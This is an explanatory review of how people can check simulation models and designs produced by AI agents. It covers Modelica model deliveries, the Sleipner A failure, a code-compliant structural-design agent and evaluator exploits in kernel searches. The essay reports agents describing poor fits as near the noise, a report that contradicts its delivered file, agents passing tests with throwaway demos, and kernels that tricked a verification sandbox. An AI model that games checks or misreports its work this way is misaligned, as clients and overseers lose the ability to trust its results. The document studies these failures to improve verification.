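Companies often plan to have a person approve an agent's work, but that person can only catch errors they can recognise. According to *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills researchers need, people without a command of their topic may accept plausible but flawed output. Chiang and He's newcomer could not have relied on plausibility to catch either error, because the false methane loss looked like real chemistry and the coverage error came with a fluent explanation.

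The errors in this section become much easier to catch when the approver has a specific comparison to make.

| Error | What the approver sees | Comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet speed of 14.6 m/s | A smooth flow of the right shape | Speed calculated from flow rate, pressure, temperature and area |
| Missing gas density | Less methane near the hot copper | Methane along the tube with the reaction off |
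| Surface fills too fast | Coverage below 100% and a good mass balance | Filling time calculated from published rates |
| Caprock that does not seal | The same output as the correct model | Each layer's permeability against the request |
| Wrong diffusion option | A believable number | The option's description in the manual |

Someone with school mathematics could do most of these comparisons, but choosing them takes knowledge of the field. An expert can choose them once, before the work starts, and a newcomer can then apply them to every new version. This is the best argument for fixed checks at each stage. Park and colleagues write that silent errors can be caught only by inspecting the script. That seems too pessimistic, since the first three comparisons check the numbers rather than the script.

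The approver also needs to know which choices the agent made. Plain-language requests leave many of these open, and *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) points out that different choices can give models that are all physically valid but scientifically different. Taverniers and colleagues' system logs every default that its rules supply, but it can't identify the values that the language model filled in, which an approver would most want to see.

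A simulation agent called MarkovSim asks the engineer about such choices. Before it builds anything, it asks for missing information, such as the size of a part or the direction of a load, and waits for the engineer to approve its plan. Later it asks when it is uncertain, stuck or facing an important decision. A customer who knows what the part is for could answer some of these questions without understanding finite elements, but probably could not judge the plan's choice of material model. In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested the agent on six finite element problems, three times each, and it passed 16 of the 18 runs. Another agent played the engineer, so the tests don't show how well people would do.

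It is also unclear how much the newcomer to graphene did alone. The study's second author, Shih-Ming He, had already published experiments on this kind of reactor, and the paper does not say who did the audit that found the faults in Claude's equations.

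## Machine models supplied by agents and accepted against measurements

Nobody checked the graphene simulation against growth in a real reactor. When a company orders a simulation model from an engineering office, it usually decides whether to accept the model by comparing it with measurements. The client supplies a description of a device and recorded measurements, and the model has to reproduce the measurements to an agreed accuracy. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) used this procedure with AI agents as the supplier. They had 16 language models build simulation models of four simulated systems and one real switching magnet, then examined what a client can conclude when a simulation model passes. One passed even though it describes a motor that delivers almost twice as much energy as it takes in, which is physically impossible.

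### Models assembled from parts

The agents worked in Modelica, an open language for modelling physical systems. A Modelica model states equations rather than a sequence of calculations, and the compiler works out how to solve them together. Engineers usually build a model by joining library components, such as resistors, springs and gears, at connectors. An electrical connector has a voltage and a current, and a rotational one has an angle and a torque.

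The Modelica language specification requires the voltages at a joint to be equal and the currents to add up to zero. If a battery sends 3 amperes into a joint and a lamp takes 1, the third branch must take 2. The total power entering the joint is the shared voltage times the sum of the currents. That sum is zero, so no energy can appear or vanish there. Likewise, the angles at a joint must be equal and the torques must add up to zero.

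An agent could also fit a black-box model, which is a formula fitted directly to the measurements without representing the machine's parts. Frochte and Schmidt required library components because an engineer can check each one against a data sheet and change it for the next version of the product.

The simulated systems were a weight on a spring, a sled on a spring, a DC motor with a flywheel, and a battery-driven drive train. Frochte and Schmidt generated the measurements for these four from hidden reference models and added random sensor noise. Each handover contained a short description, recordings of several experiments, the noise level of each sensor, and the rules on permitted components. The descriptions were deliberately incomplete. For example, the sled's description did not mention friction, so the agent had to find it in the data.

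The agents ran in standard coding programs such as Claude Code and Codex and had access to a Modelica compiler and simulator. Each agent wrote its own program to fit the model's parameters, decided when to stop, and returned a model file with a report. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback.

### Six layers of acceptance

| Layer | What it asks | How the evaluators checked |
|---|---|---|
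| Permitted components | Does the model compile, with its physics built from the allowed library? | Compiler, and a reading of the file |
| Parameters | Are the fitted values right? | Comparison with the hidden reference or, for the magnet, with known values |
| Behaviour | Does the model reproduce the recordings? | New simulations from the delivered file |
| Physical invariant | Does it obey a law that holds whatever the parameter values are? | Power balance inside the motor |
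| Expert reading | Could an engineer adapt it to a changed device? | The magnet's builder read seven models |
| File against report | Does the file contain what the report claims? | Comparison of values and recalculated errors |

Only a model that passes the first layer is graded on the others, and it gets a separate verdict on each. Frochte and Schmidt added the invariant and the comparison with the report after noticing deliveries that the existing checks had passed or misjudged. They then applied both additions to every earlier delivery. These checks catch real errors, but a model could still have a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

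The behaviour layer needs a threshold because even a perfect model cannot match noisy measurements exactly. The evaluators square each difference between model and measurement, average the squares and take the root. They divide this root-mean-square error by the sensor's noise level σ, so a perfect model scores about 1. If the model also has a systematic error b, unrelated to the noise, the squares add up:

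error² = σ² + b²

The threshold is √2, about 1.41. At that score, error² is 2σ², so the systematic error b equals the noise σ. Models with a larger systematic error are rejected. With a sensor noise of 0.5 amperes, the total error may reach 0.71 amperes. The exact threshold hardly matters here, since any value between 1.3 and 1.6 would have accepted between 84 and 87 of the models for the simulated systems.

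### A motor that creates energy

In the drive train, a battery feeds a DC motor that turns a load through a gear. The recordings contain only the battery current and the output speed. Qwen3.8, a language model small enough to run on a company's own hardware, produced one model of the drive train. This drive-train model scored 1.03 on every experiment in the handover, including one the agent was not allowed to use for fitting, and it passed five more that no agent had seen. The hidden reference models score between 0.98 and 1.06, so a noticeably better fit was not possible.

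Two equations link electricity and rotation in such a motor. Turning at speed ω generates a voltage v = k·ω, called the back-EMF, that opposes the battery, and a current i produces a torque τ = k·i. For a motor with permanent magnets, k is the same constant in both equations. The electrical power going in is v·i = k·ω·i, and the mechanical power coming out is τ·ω = k·i·ω, so the two are equal. The Modelica library provides the coupling as one component with one k. The documentation for JuliaHub's *Analog.Basic.RotationalEMF*, the equivalent component in the Dyad language, labels its single parameter as both the torque constant and the back-EMF constant.

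Qwen's agent rebuilt the coupling from a voltage source, a torque source and two blocks that each multiply a signal by a constant, instead of using the library component. The rules allowed all of these parts, and the result would have been correct if both blocks had used the same constant. But the agent fitted the constants separately and got 0.614 for the voltage and 1.158 for the torque, so the coupling puts out 1.89 times the power it takes in. In the first 20-second experiment, 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy go in and 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy come out.

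The recordings could not reveal this. The current obeys

L·di/dt = U − R·i − kₑ·ω

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance (which slows changes in the current) and kₑ the back-EMF constant. Multiplying U, R, L and kₑ by the same number leaves the solution for the current unchanged. The torque depends only on the current and the torque constant, so the speed doesn't change either. An invented motor turning steadily at 90 radians per second shows the effect:

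| | Correct model | Electrical values halved |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | 100 V | 50 V |
| Resistance | 1 Ω | 0.5 Ω |
| Back-EMF constant | 1 | 0.5 |
| Torque constant | 1 | 1 |
| Back-EMF | 90 V | 45 V |
| Current | 10 A | 10 A |
| Torque | 10 N·m | 10 N·m |
| Electrical power into the coupling | 900 W | 450 W |
| Mechanical power out | 900 W | 900 W |

Both columns would give identical curves for current and speed even if the recording were ten times as long or the sensors were perfect. A voltmeter reading would show which column is correct. In Qwen's model, the battery voltage, resistance and inductance were all too low by a factor of about 1.87, so an engineer who used it to choose a battery would underestimate the energy needed by almost half.

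Checking the power balance reveals the error without any measurement. The evaluators simulate the model, compare the two powers at the coupling, and reject the model if their ratio typically differs from 1 by more than 1%. The balance is a physical invariant, meaning that it must hold for any parameter values. In general, the power entering a model equals the power leaving it plus the losses and the rate at which stored energy increases. The coupling neither stores nor loses energy, so the two powers there must be equal.

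The parameter layer returned no verdict on this model because it has two constants where the reference has one. A client could count "no verdict" as a failure, but that rule would also have rejected eight other drive-train models that reached the noise level and conserve energy at the coupling.

The error occurred in only one of the 68 models that contained a motor and met the component rules. Of these, 64 used the library coupling and four rebuilt it, one with two different constants. Requiring the library component would prevent the error, but Frochte and Schmidt chose not to list each permitted part because the list would give away part of the structure the agents were supposed to find.

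### Thirteen assemblies for one drive train

Suppose two parts of a machine are bolted together and only one of them rubs against something. A model can assign the friction to either part and simulate the same motion. If an engineer later redesigns one of the parts, the two versions of the model give different predictions. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several models fit the description and the data, and nothing else provided shows which one is right.

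The 27 drive-train models that reached the noise level used 13 different assemblies of components, including the one that creates energy. Other assemblies might reach it too, since these 13 are only the ones that agents delivered. Many of the differences are harmless, such as whether the motor's rotor and the load count as one rotating mass or two. But the models also differ in the kind of friction they use. The hidden reference has viscous friction, which grows with speed, while some of the delivered models have a constant friction torque of about 17.4 newton-metres.

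Once the drive is up to speed, its speed stays within 15% of the average in every experiment. The viscous torque therefore varies by less than 3 newton-metres, while the brake applies between 50 and 600. A statistical comparison over about 14,000 data points clearly favours viscous friction, but the errors of both versions of the model stay within 1.03 times the noise, so a practical tolerance would accept either. Their predictions would differ noticeably only if a load almost stopped the drive, at about four times the usual current.

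For this reason, the evaluators did not require a model to use the same components as the hidden reference model. Scoring similarity to the reference would have penalised an agent for using a separate spring and damper instead of the library's combined spring-damper, even though the equations are the same.

Ordinary software tests also don't determine the structure of the code that passes them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to write a library and let them query the tests. The agents passed by putting what the tests checked for into a throwaway demo, while the library itself was unused or missing.

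The component rule can exclude models that fit the measurements but fail when the device changes. For the weight on a spring, a black box fitted to the same data passed the behaviour layer and all five unseen experiments, and only the component rule excluded it. Frochte and Schmidt then changed the devices, for example by making the weight 50% heavier, and made the same change in the delivered models. All 39 passing models of the spring and the flywheel motor stayed within the threshold, while the black boxes exceeded it by a factor of a hundred or more.

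That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a black-box model has no mass parameter to change. When the researchers translated the spring's black-box model into a mass, a spring and a damper, it also passed. But someone has to do the translation, and it works this neatly only when the black-box model has the same mathematical form as the device.

Components don't help where the data left a part undetermined. Only 6 of 19 sled models passed on the changed sleds, because three levels of force had not been enough to determine the friction. In the flywheel motor, the current settles in about half a millisecond, but the recordings have one sample every 50 milliseconds, so they contain almost no information about the inductance. One model had passed with half the correct inductance, and tripling the input raised its error to 6.3 times the noise.

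### Poor fits that the agents delivered anyway

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved all four simulated tasks every time. Seven of the 16 language models never reached the noise level, and Frochte and Schmidt stopped testing them after three tasks. The other nine had 138 graded runs on the simulated systems:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Solved | 85 |
| Above the threshold on the agent's own fitting data | 40 |
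| Within it on the fitting data, above it on the validation experiment | 6 |
| File without the fitted values | 2 |
| No model that the evaluators could grade | 5 |

Each language model had only three to five runs per task. A model that succeeds 29% of the time would still succeed in three out of three runs about once in 40 tries. The evidence is stronger for Opus 5 and Sol, which had 12 successes each across the four tasks, but the tasks use simulated data from systems close to textbook examples.

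Excluding the two files that lacked their fitted values, 46 models met the component rules but failed on behaviour. Forty of them already exceeded the threshold on the data the agent had used for fitting, typically with an error 3.6 times the noise. The agent could have noticed this by dividing its error by the noise level given in the task text. In 23 of these runs, the agent reported an excess error or a limitation of the structure but delivered the model anyway. In another 11, it described a poor fit as close to the noise. In one of those, it reported an error of 0.858 amperes for a noise of 0.5 amperes and concluded that "all RMSE values sit at or just above the noise floor". That error is 1.72 times the noise, which means a systematic error of about 0.7 amperes.

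The handover had not said how close was close enough, and a human supplier might have asked. These agents had no client to ask.

Many of the poor fits for the spring and the sled came from joining samples of the applied force with straight lines. The recordings gave the force every 0.05 seconds, and the agents had to decide what happened in between. Straight lines turn a sudden push into a ramp, and no choice of mass or stiffness can correct that error. Of the 22 runs on these tasks that missed the threshold on their own fitting data, 17 used plain straight lines, while none of the 38 solved runs did.

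The shared mistake also led eight runs, with language models from four vendors, to estimate the sled's mass about 2.5% too low. Two of the estimates, from Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreed to four significant figures. A client who had ordered the machine model from both would probably have taken that agreement as confirmation, just as a majority vote can approve programs that fail together.

### Stating the threshold

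Frochte and Schmidt repeated three combinations of task and language model that had mostly failed this way. Some runs used the original text, others added the threshold, and the rest added both the threshold and an instruction to compare every error with it, repair the model if necessary and report any errors that still exceeded it.

| Runs that solved the task | Original text | Threshold | Threshold and instruction |
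|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, spring | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, sled | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8, sled | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In total, 13 of the 24 runs with a stated threshold succeeded, compared with none of the nine without it. The researchers picked combinations that had failed before, so these runs don't show how a stated threshold affects agents that already succeed. However, the new runs with the original text make luck an unlikely explanation for the gain.

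Stating the threshold improved the agents' reports more reliably than their models. Of the 24 agents, 23 compared their errors with the threshold (the other wrote no report), and none described a fit above it as close to the noise. On the sled, Sonnet 5 mostly still delivered a poor fit, but now reported it as poor. Every run that succeeded had found a better way to reconstruct the force between samples. Telling the agents when the force switched on and off might therefore have helped even more, but nobody tested that.

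### A report about a different file

In one run on the spring, Tencent's Hy4 reported fitted values that were all within 0.1% of the correct ones, but the file it delivered still contained the rough starting values. When the evaluators simulated the file, the error was 750 times the noise.

This mistake is easy to make because the agents do their fitting outside the file. They override the compiled model's parameters, or fit their own copy of the equations in Python, and the file changes only if the agent writes the result back. The researchers could compare fitted values for 120 of the 133 models that met the component rules, and two of those files differed from their reports. Both had already failed the behaviour layer, because the evaluators recalculated the errors from the file. A client who relied instead on the errors in Hy4's report would have accepted a useless model.

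*Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026) describes Pufibara, a program that runs Modelica agents. The program stores each simulation result with the exact version of the model that produced it, so a good result from an old version can't count in favour of a new one. The agent also keeps a list of requirements with the evidence for each, and must explicitly submit the version it chooses.

Pufibara solved 202 of 232 Modelica tasks with each of two language models, while Claude Code solved 185 and 187. Wang designed both the program and the tasks, and compared complete systems, so the gain may have little to do with tracking versions. The agent also writes the list of requirements, so if it omits conservation of energy, nothing in the list would prompt a check of the motor's power balance.

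### Two models of one magnet

The real device was an electromagnet that pulls a flat piece of iron, the armature, against a spring. It had no hidden reference model. Its builder supplied the data and judged the results.

Overall error is a poor way to judge a model of such a device. The armature closes at up to 1.68 metres per second, so a model that is otherwise right but closes 0.1 milliseconds late can be briefly wrong by 0.17 millimetres. The bounce after an off-centre impact can easily cause a shift like that. The researchers therefore compared nine features, such as closing times, release times and peak speeds, with tolerances of 5–30%. They settled on the list after seeing one run. Of 35 models, 14 passed, while only one would have passed the √2 threshold with an assumed error scale in place of the noise. The nine-feature test is lenient, though, since five of the seven models whose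 behaviour the builder rated "not good" passed it.

The builder judged that two models, one from Opus 5 and one from Kimi K3, behaved equally well. Each was good or reasonable on 29 of 30 criteria. The builder then read both files without knowing which language model had produced each one. For a magnet with different dimensions, the builder would adapt the Opus model but would have to refit the Kimi model.

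The magnet's inner and outer poles have measured radii of 4.9 and 11.5 millimetres. Opus 5 modelled both, with radii of 5.35 and 11.67 millimetres. Kimi's model has a single gap with a radius of 4.17 millimetres and no outer pole. It also gives the magnetic field that bulges out around the gap a width of 68 millimetres, which corresponds to nothing in the device, and it double-counts the small air gap that remains after closing. These numbers compensate for one another well enough to reproduce the recordings. If the builder wanted an outer pole of 13 millimetres, they could change one number in the Opus model, but Kimi's model has no parameter for it.

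No behavioural test in the study distinguished the two, and the parameter layer was of little use because the handover contained no measured pole radii. The verdict on reuse is based on one expert's reading of seven files, and nobody has tested it by building a changed magnet. The builder may be Schmidt himself, who had published measurements of the device with a colleague.

The client can influence what kind of model the agent supplies. In another version of the handover, the builder supplied a fuller briefing that included a cutaway drawing with one length marked. Four of the five machine models produced by Opus 5 then had a pole radius within 1% of the measured value, because the agent took the radius from the drawing instead of fitting it.

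## Structural design: the Sleipner A platform and an agent with built-in checks

Structural engineers can rarely check a model against the real structure beforehand, because each large structure is different and carries its full load for the first time after it is built. The concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, failed at that stage in August 1991. Its designers had used an established finite element program, and their work had passed several reviews. In 2026 researchers described an AI system that designs structures and runs three layers of checks on every design. Those checks catch many mistakes, but as published, they would probably have missed the Sleipner errors.

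### How the base sank

The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. Small triangular gaps, called tricells, remained where the cells met (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000, *Failure of an Offshore Platform*). Sleipner A's 32 tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater once the tops of the cells were submerged, so their walls had to withstand the pressure of the fjord water.

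On 23 August the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into deep water near Stavanger to prepare for floating the deck over it. This manoeuvre takes such a base about 20 metres deeper than it will be in service. A tricell wall failed about 5 metres short of the planned depth, and water entered a shaft faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. All 22 people on board escaped. The structure was worth about $180 million, and Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

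Statoil, the state oil company in charge of the project, found three errors, which Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) lists:

- The finite element analysis of the whole base, with 23,000 elements, gave only 53% of the correct shear force in the area that failed. Shear is the force that tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next.
- The steel reinforcement in the corners of the tricells could not handle the forces there.
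- Nobody designed the joint between the tricell walls separately. It got the same shear reinforcement as the walls beside it.

The first error is an underestimate of 47%. Later accounts give 43% or 45%.

Two details of the steel mattered most. The stirrups, which are bars that tie the two faces of a wall together, stopped just below the place where the wall failed. The T-headed bars, which were about a metre long with steel plates on their ends, ran across the corner, and the crack went around those ends. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued upwards, or if the T-headed bars had been about half a metre longer. Either change would probably have saved the base that day, but would not have given it the required margin. The wall failed at about 65 metres of water, and it had to resist 70 metres with a safety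 factor of 1.5, or 105 metres.

The Norwegian concrete code of 1977 also overestimated how much compression along a wall helps it resist shear, and predicted that this wall would fail at 120 metres. If that prediction used the correct forces, as Collins and colleagues' comparison with the real failure suggests, the wall would have met the code even without the finite element error.

After the accident, Collins and Vecchio analysed the wall with a finite element program whose model of reinforced concrete under load was based on years of laboratory tests. Its first run predicted failure at 62 metres. They already knew roughly what the answer should be, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast. Norwegian Contractors also had eight sections of the structure tested at full scale, and according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the tests confirmed the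 cause.

### Half the force on a coarse mesh

*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, reproduces the finite element error on a simplified tricell wall. The wall spans 5 metres between its supports. Under a pressure of 1 newton per square metre, a slice of the wall 1 metre high carries a total load of 5 newtons, and by symmetry each support takes 2.5. The shear force is therefore 2.5 newtons at the ends and falls evenly to zero in the middle.

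An engineer could model half of the wall with a single rectangular element of a simple type that calculates stress only at its centre. The shear there is 1.25 newtons, half the value at the end. The forces at the element's nodes still add up to exactly 2.5 newtons at the support, because the program balances forces at the nodes on any mesh. The total load and the total support force therefore agree exactly, even though an engineer who takes the shear from the element's stress will provide steel for only half the force.

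With n equal elements in the half wall, the centre of the last one lies 1.25/n metres from the end, so it gives a shear of 2.5 − 1.25/n newtons.

| Elements in half the wall | Shear from the last element | Shortfall | End force from the nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 N | 50% | 2.5 N |
| 2 | 1.88 N | 25% | 2.5 N |
| 4 | 2.19 N | 12.5% | 2.5 N |
| 8 | 2.34 N | 6% | 2.5 N |

The jump from 1.25 to 1.88 shows that the mesh was too coarse, even if nobody knows the true value. Each further jump is half the size of the one before, so the engineer can also estimate that the series will converge to 2.5.

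Sleipner's actual elements were skewed as well as large. When NAFEMS used a similarly distorted mesh, the calculated shear was 48% too low even at the point where the program evaluated it, and 62% below the force at the end of the wall.

Even a fine mesh can give the wrong shear, because the wall meets its support at a sharp corner. The stress there is infinite in such a model, which makes the nearby stresses unreliable. On NAFEMS's finest mesh, the shear at the joint and the shear just to one side of it still differed by about 20% of the true value. Calculating the shear from the node forces, or as half the load, avoids this problem. In the simplified wall, 65 metres of water produces an end force of about 1,600 kilonewtons per metre of height, equal to the weight of more than 160 tonnes.

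### How the error got through the reviews

*Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reconstructed the design from internal reports and interviews with the engineers. Sleipner A was the twelfth base of its kind from Norwegian Contractors, but the first for which the company did the overall analysis itself. The designers made the walls thinner to save weight, then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They filled in the sharp corners with concrete, which shortened the walls. This reduced the number of elements in each wall of the computer model from six to four, a change they thought would not affect the accuracy. By the formula above, going from six equal elements along the whole wall to four raises the shortfall from 17% to 25%, so the distorted shapes probably mattered too.

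Veritec, an outside reviewer, expressed concern about irregular elements, mainly long and narrow ones. The team had two consultants examine every irregular element. The consultants proposed corrections elsewhere but none in the tricells, where the elements were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees. According to the handbook the team used, elements skewed by up to 45 degrees generally give good results, and an earlier platform had similar elements in another part of its base.

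Later steps made the error harder to see. The printed report of the analysis showed only some of the results, and the firm that designed the reinforcement received the rest as data. To save work, that firm drew the tricell once with every bar in place, and a separate list gave the number of bars at each height, which could be zero. Someone proposed a minimum amount of steel at every height, but the engineers rejected the idea because it would add cost and weight and they trusted the analysis.

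Engineers checked some places by hand, but the software chose which ones. It examined several thousand locations under several hundred loads and flagged the critical ones. It didn't flag the ends of the tricell walls because it used too low a force and too high a strength for them.

Wackers goes too far in concluding that there was "NO ERROR", only a series of sensible improvements that looked like errors afterwards. He explains convincingly why nobody looked at this wall, but the calculated force was wrong by a factor of almost two, and dividing the load by two would have revealed the mistake. A professor of marine engineering told him that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen the problem. Statoil's investigators found that the design had relied on the overall analysis, with few independent evaluations of its results.

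The engineers returned to the hand methods of the first platforms of this type to design the replacement. By the time new computer results were available, the design was finished and most of the structure was built. The structure was successfully joined to its deck in April 1993.

### An agent that designs to building codes

Collins and colleagues mainly advised checking computer results with simple calculations. Luo, Lin and colleagues automate a different set of checks in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026). A user describes a beam, truss or frame in plain language. A language model, DeepSeek V4 in the main tests, chooses the dimensions and materials, and ordinary software analyses the structure.

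The first layer tests the finite element software with ten standard problems, two for each of five types of structure. For simple beams, the results must be within 1% of the textbook formula. For the other types, they must be within 2–3% of a reference value, usually from a separate Ansys model. Any change to the software must pass all ten tests before it is used.

The second layer checks the model before analysis. It requires nodes, at least one fixed support condition and correctly applied loads. A model can pass these automatic checks even if its nodes don't connect or it has too few restraints to hold a beam in place. The system also draws the structure and asks the user to confirm its dimensions, supports and loads. With such a drawing, the customer for the steel arm in the first section could have noticed a second support. The main experiments, however, used a script to supply the user's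 answers, so they did not test whether people notice such mistakes.

The third layer compares the results with limits based on the Chinese building codes. For example, a cantilever may deflect by at most 1/200 of its length. For the one-metre steel arm this is 5 mm, the same as the customer's limit. The 35 mm bar, which deflects by 5.8 mm, would exceed this limit by 17%. The system would then give the model that figure, instruct it to increase the height of the section, and repeat the analysis, up to ten times. Once a design passes, a second loop scores it for safety, economy, efficiency and sustainability, and tries to improve the score.

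Luo and colleagues tested the system on 44 cases, ten times each.

| Structure | Cases | Compliant without the loops | Compliant with the loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beam | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

A single prompt, a single agent with tools, and the five agents without the loops all reached 56.8%, so neither the tools nor dividing the work made a difference on its own. The gain came from returning specific violations to the model. The finished designs also used 5.8% less material on average.

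The 98.6% is the share of designs that pass the system's own code check. The system revises each design until it passes or runs out of attempts, so a high figure is unsurprising, and it can't reveal a missing or mistaken rule. Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work. Their descriptions of the test set also conflict. In one, eight simply supported beams and no continuous beams are classed as undersized at the start, but in the results every simply supported beam complies from the start and four continuous beams do not.

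They switched off parts of the feedback on nine of the cases, but did not measure what each layer contributes. Compliance fell from 100% to 71.1% without the loop that repairs violations, and stayed at 100% without the loop that improves the score. Nobody has tested the system without the ten standard problems or the check of the model, so the only argument for those two layers is that they are sensible precautions.

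About six of the 440 runs still failed, all of them on frames. The loops can change the size of a beam or column but not the layout, and these layouts could not meet the limits. The system marked these designs as failed and listed the remaining violations, so an engineer would know to start again.

### The three layers applied to Sleipner A

Luo and colleagues' system handles flat structures of beams and bars, and nobody has used it for anything like Sleipner A. The table below lists whether checks of the kind they describe would have caught each error, based on analysis rather than an experiment.

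| Sleipner error | Standard problems | Check of the model | Code check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, distorted elements gave too little shear | No | No | No |
| The code overestimated the wall's strength | No | No | No |
| Stirrups stopped too low and T-headed bars were too short | No | No | Only with a rule for such details |
| Nobody designed the joint separately | No | No | Only if the joint was on the list of parts to check |

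The standard problems would have missed the first error because they test the software, and the fault lay in how the designers divided up this particular wall. The tests also compare deflection, bending moment and stress, but don't compare shear force separately. A similar gap in testing had hidden the fault in the program from Hamdi and colleagues' study, which passed on a cube but failed on a distorted mesh. The check of the model would have found nothing wrong with the nodes, supports and loads, and a person looking at the drawing would have seen the right shape. The code check would then have compared an underestimated force with an overestimated strength.

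Adding a mesh check to the second layer would have helped most. The software could repeat each analysis on a finer mesh, or compare the shear at the two ends of a wall with the load between them. Neither check requires a language model. Ivar Holand (1997) of SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil's investigators, listed automatic warnings in commercial software among the lessons of the accident. A finer mesh would not have corrected the code's strength rule, though. Correcting that rule required either tests on real concrete or a different theory based on such tests.

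Optimization increases the danger from a calculated force that is too low, because trimming material can remove the surplus strength that would have compensated for the mistake. With the loops on, the average of the designs' lowest safety factors fell from 10.4 to 6.7. The first designs were wastefully heavy, so this reduction is good engineering if the forces are right. Sleipner's designers also trimmed material, specifying some outer walls at 490 mm instead of 500.

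### Guidance and reported incidents

Professional bodies have mostly responded to AI by restating who is responsible. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) states that engineers remain responsible for the final decision and that AI-assisted work must meet the usual safety standards. Engineering New Zealand's *AI in professional practice* describes AI as an assistant, not a decision-maker. This guidance makes clear who is responsible if a structure collapses, but it doesn't help anyone find errors in the design calculations, such as a wrong shear force.

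Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers gives more specific guidance in *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, which covers tools that help to create finite element models. In July 2026 its *Calculation models* announced a guide to quality control for calculations done with software, and a companion to *Calculation models* deals with language models. The accompanying *Calculation model design and check certificate* covers the designer's own check, a review by a technical manager, and whether the data are complete, the methods suitable and the results "consistent with inputs and expectations". Comparing a wall's end shear with half its load is one way to check that the results are consistent.

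A limited search found no published structural failure or near miss that investigators had traced to a language model. This is weak evidence of safety, because Britain's reporting scheme, Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS), relies on voluntary reports, and an engineer who finds a wrong number may not know whether an AI produced it.

The scheme's reports on ordinary software describe the same kinds of mistake as those made on Sleipner A. CROSS (2026) describes structural analysis software that held the wrong properties for a steel section. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports* describes an eight-storey building whose drawings, generated from a 3D model, were missing several columns, which nobody noticed before construction. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a slab that cracked after being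 cast with less than half the steel it needed. Nobody had independently reviewed the computer model or done a basic hand calculation.

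## Design searches that exploit their own evaluator

Sleipner's designers used less concrete because of a calculation that was badly wrong in one place. An automated design search like AlphaEvolve relies on its calculations even more heavily, because it selects among hundreds or thousands of candidates by score alone. If the evaluator fails to check for a flaw, a candidate that happens to have that flaw can score well, and the search will build on it without anyone intending to exploit the evaluator.

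### Fast programs that avoided the correctness check

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for faster kernels, the programs that run neural-network operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics processors. Language models wrote variants of a kernel, and the evaluator timed each variant and compared its output with that of PyTorch, a standard software library. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, whose common operations engineers have been tuning for years.

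Outsiders tested the kernels and could not confirm the gains, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Some kernels exploited a memory-handling fault in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check, which meant they could be very fast without computing the right answer. Sakana had tested the kernels itself before the announcement, but apparently with the same faulty evaluator.

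The company quickly issued a correction, which the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces under the date 22 February. In it, the company thanked a reader called main_horse for testing the kernels and acknowledged that this kind of search can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). They first ran their new system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark most researchers were using, and found an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had achieved fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

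In some of the flawed tasks, the correct outputs were so small that a kernel returning only zeros might pass, as with GPT-5.6 Luna's lenient finite element test. In others, the correct output hardly changed from one random input to the next. Each task also used only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass without working for any other configuration.

The new benchmark varies the inputs and starting values and measures the running time in several ways. The best kernels in its tests ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. This is much easier to believe than a 100-fold speedup, although the tasks are different and the figure again comes from Sakana.

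### Why search makes a weak check weaker

Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one bad design in 1,000. For an engineer who submits a single design, that is a good check. But if a search tries 1,000 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

With 5,000 bad candidates it is over 99%.

The chance that a passing design is good also depends on how rare good designs are. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is good, and the evaluator passes every good design and rejects 99.9% of bad ones. Among 10,000 candidates, the good one passes, and so do about ten of the 9,999 bad ones, so only about one passing candidate in eleven is good.

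Real searches can do worse than this because they pick the highest-scoring candidate that passes, not a random one. A fake 50-fold speed-up therefore beats a genuine 2.5-fold one, and the next generation of candidates inherits whatever made the winner score so well.

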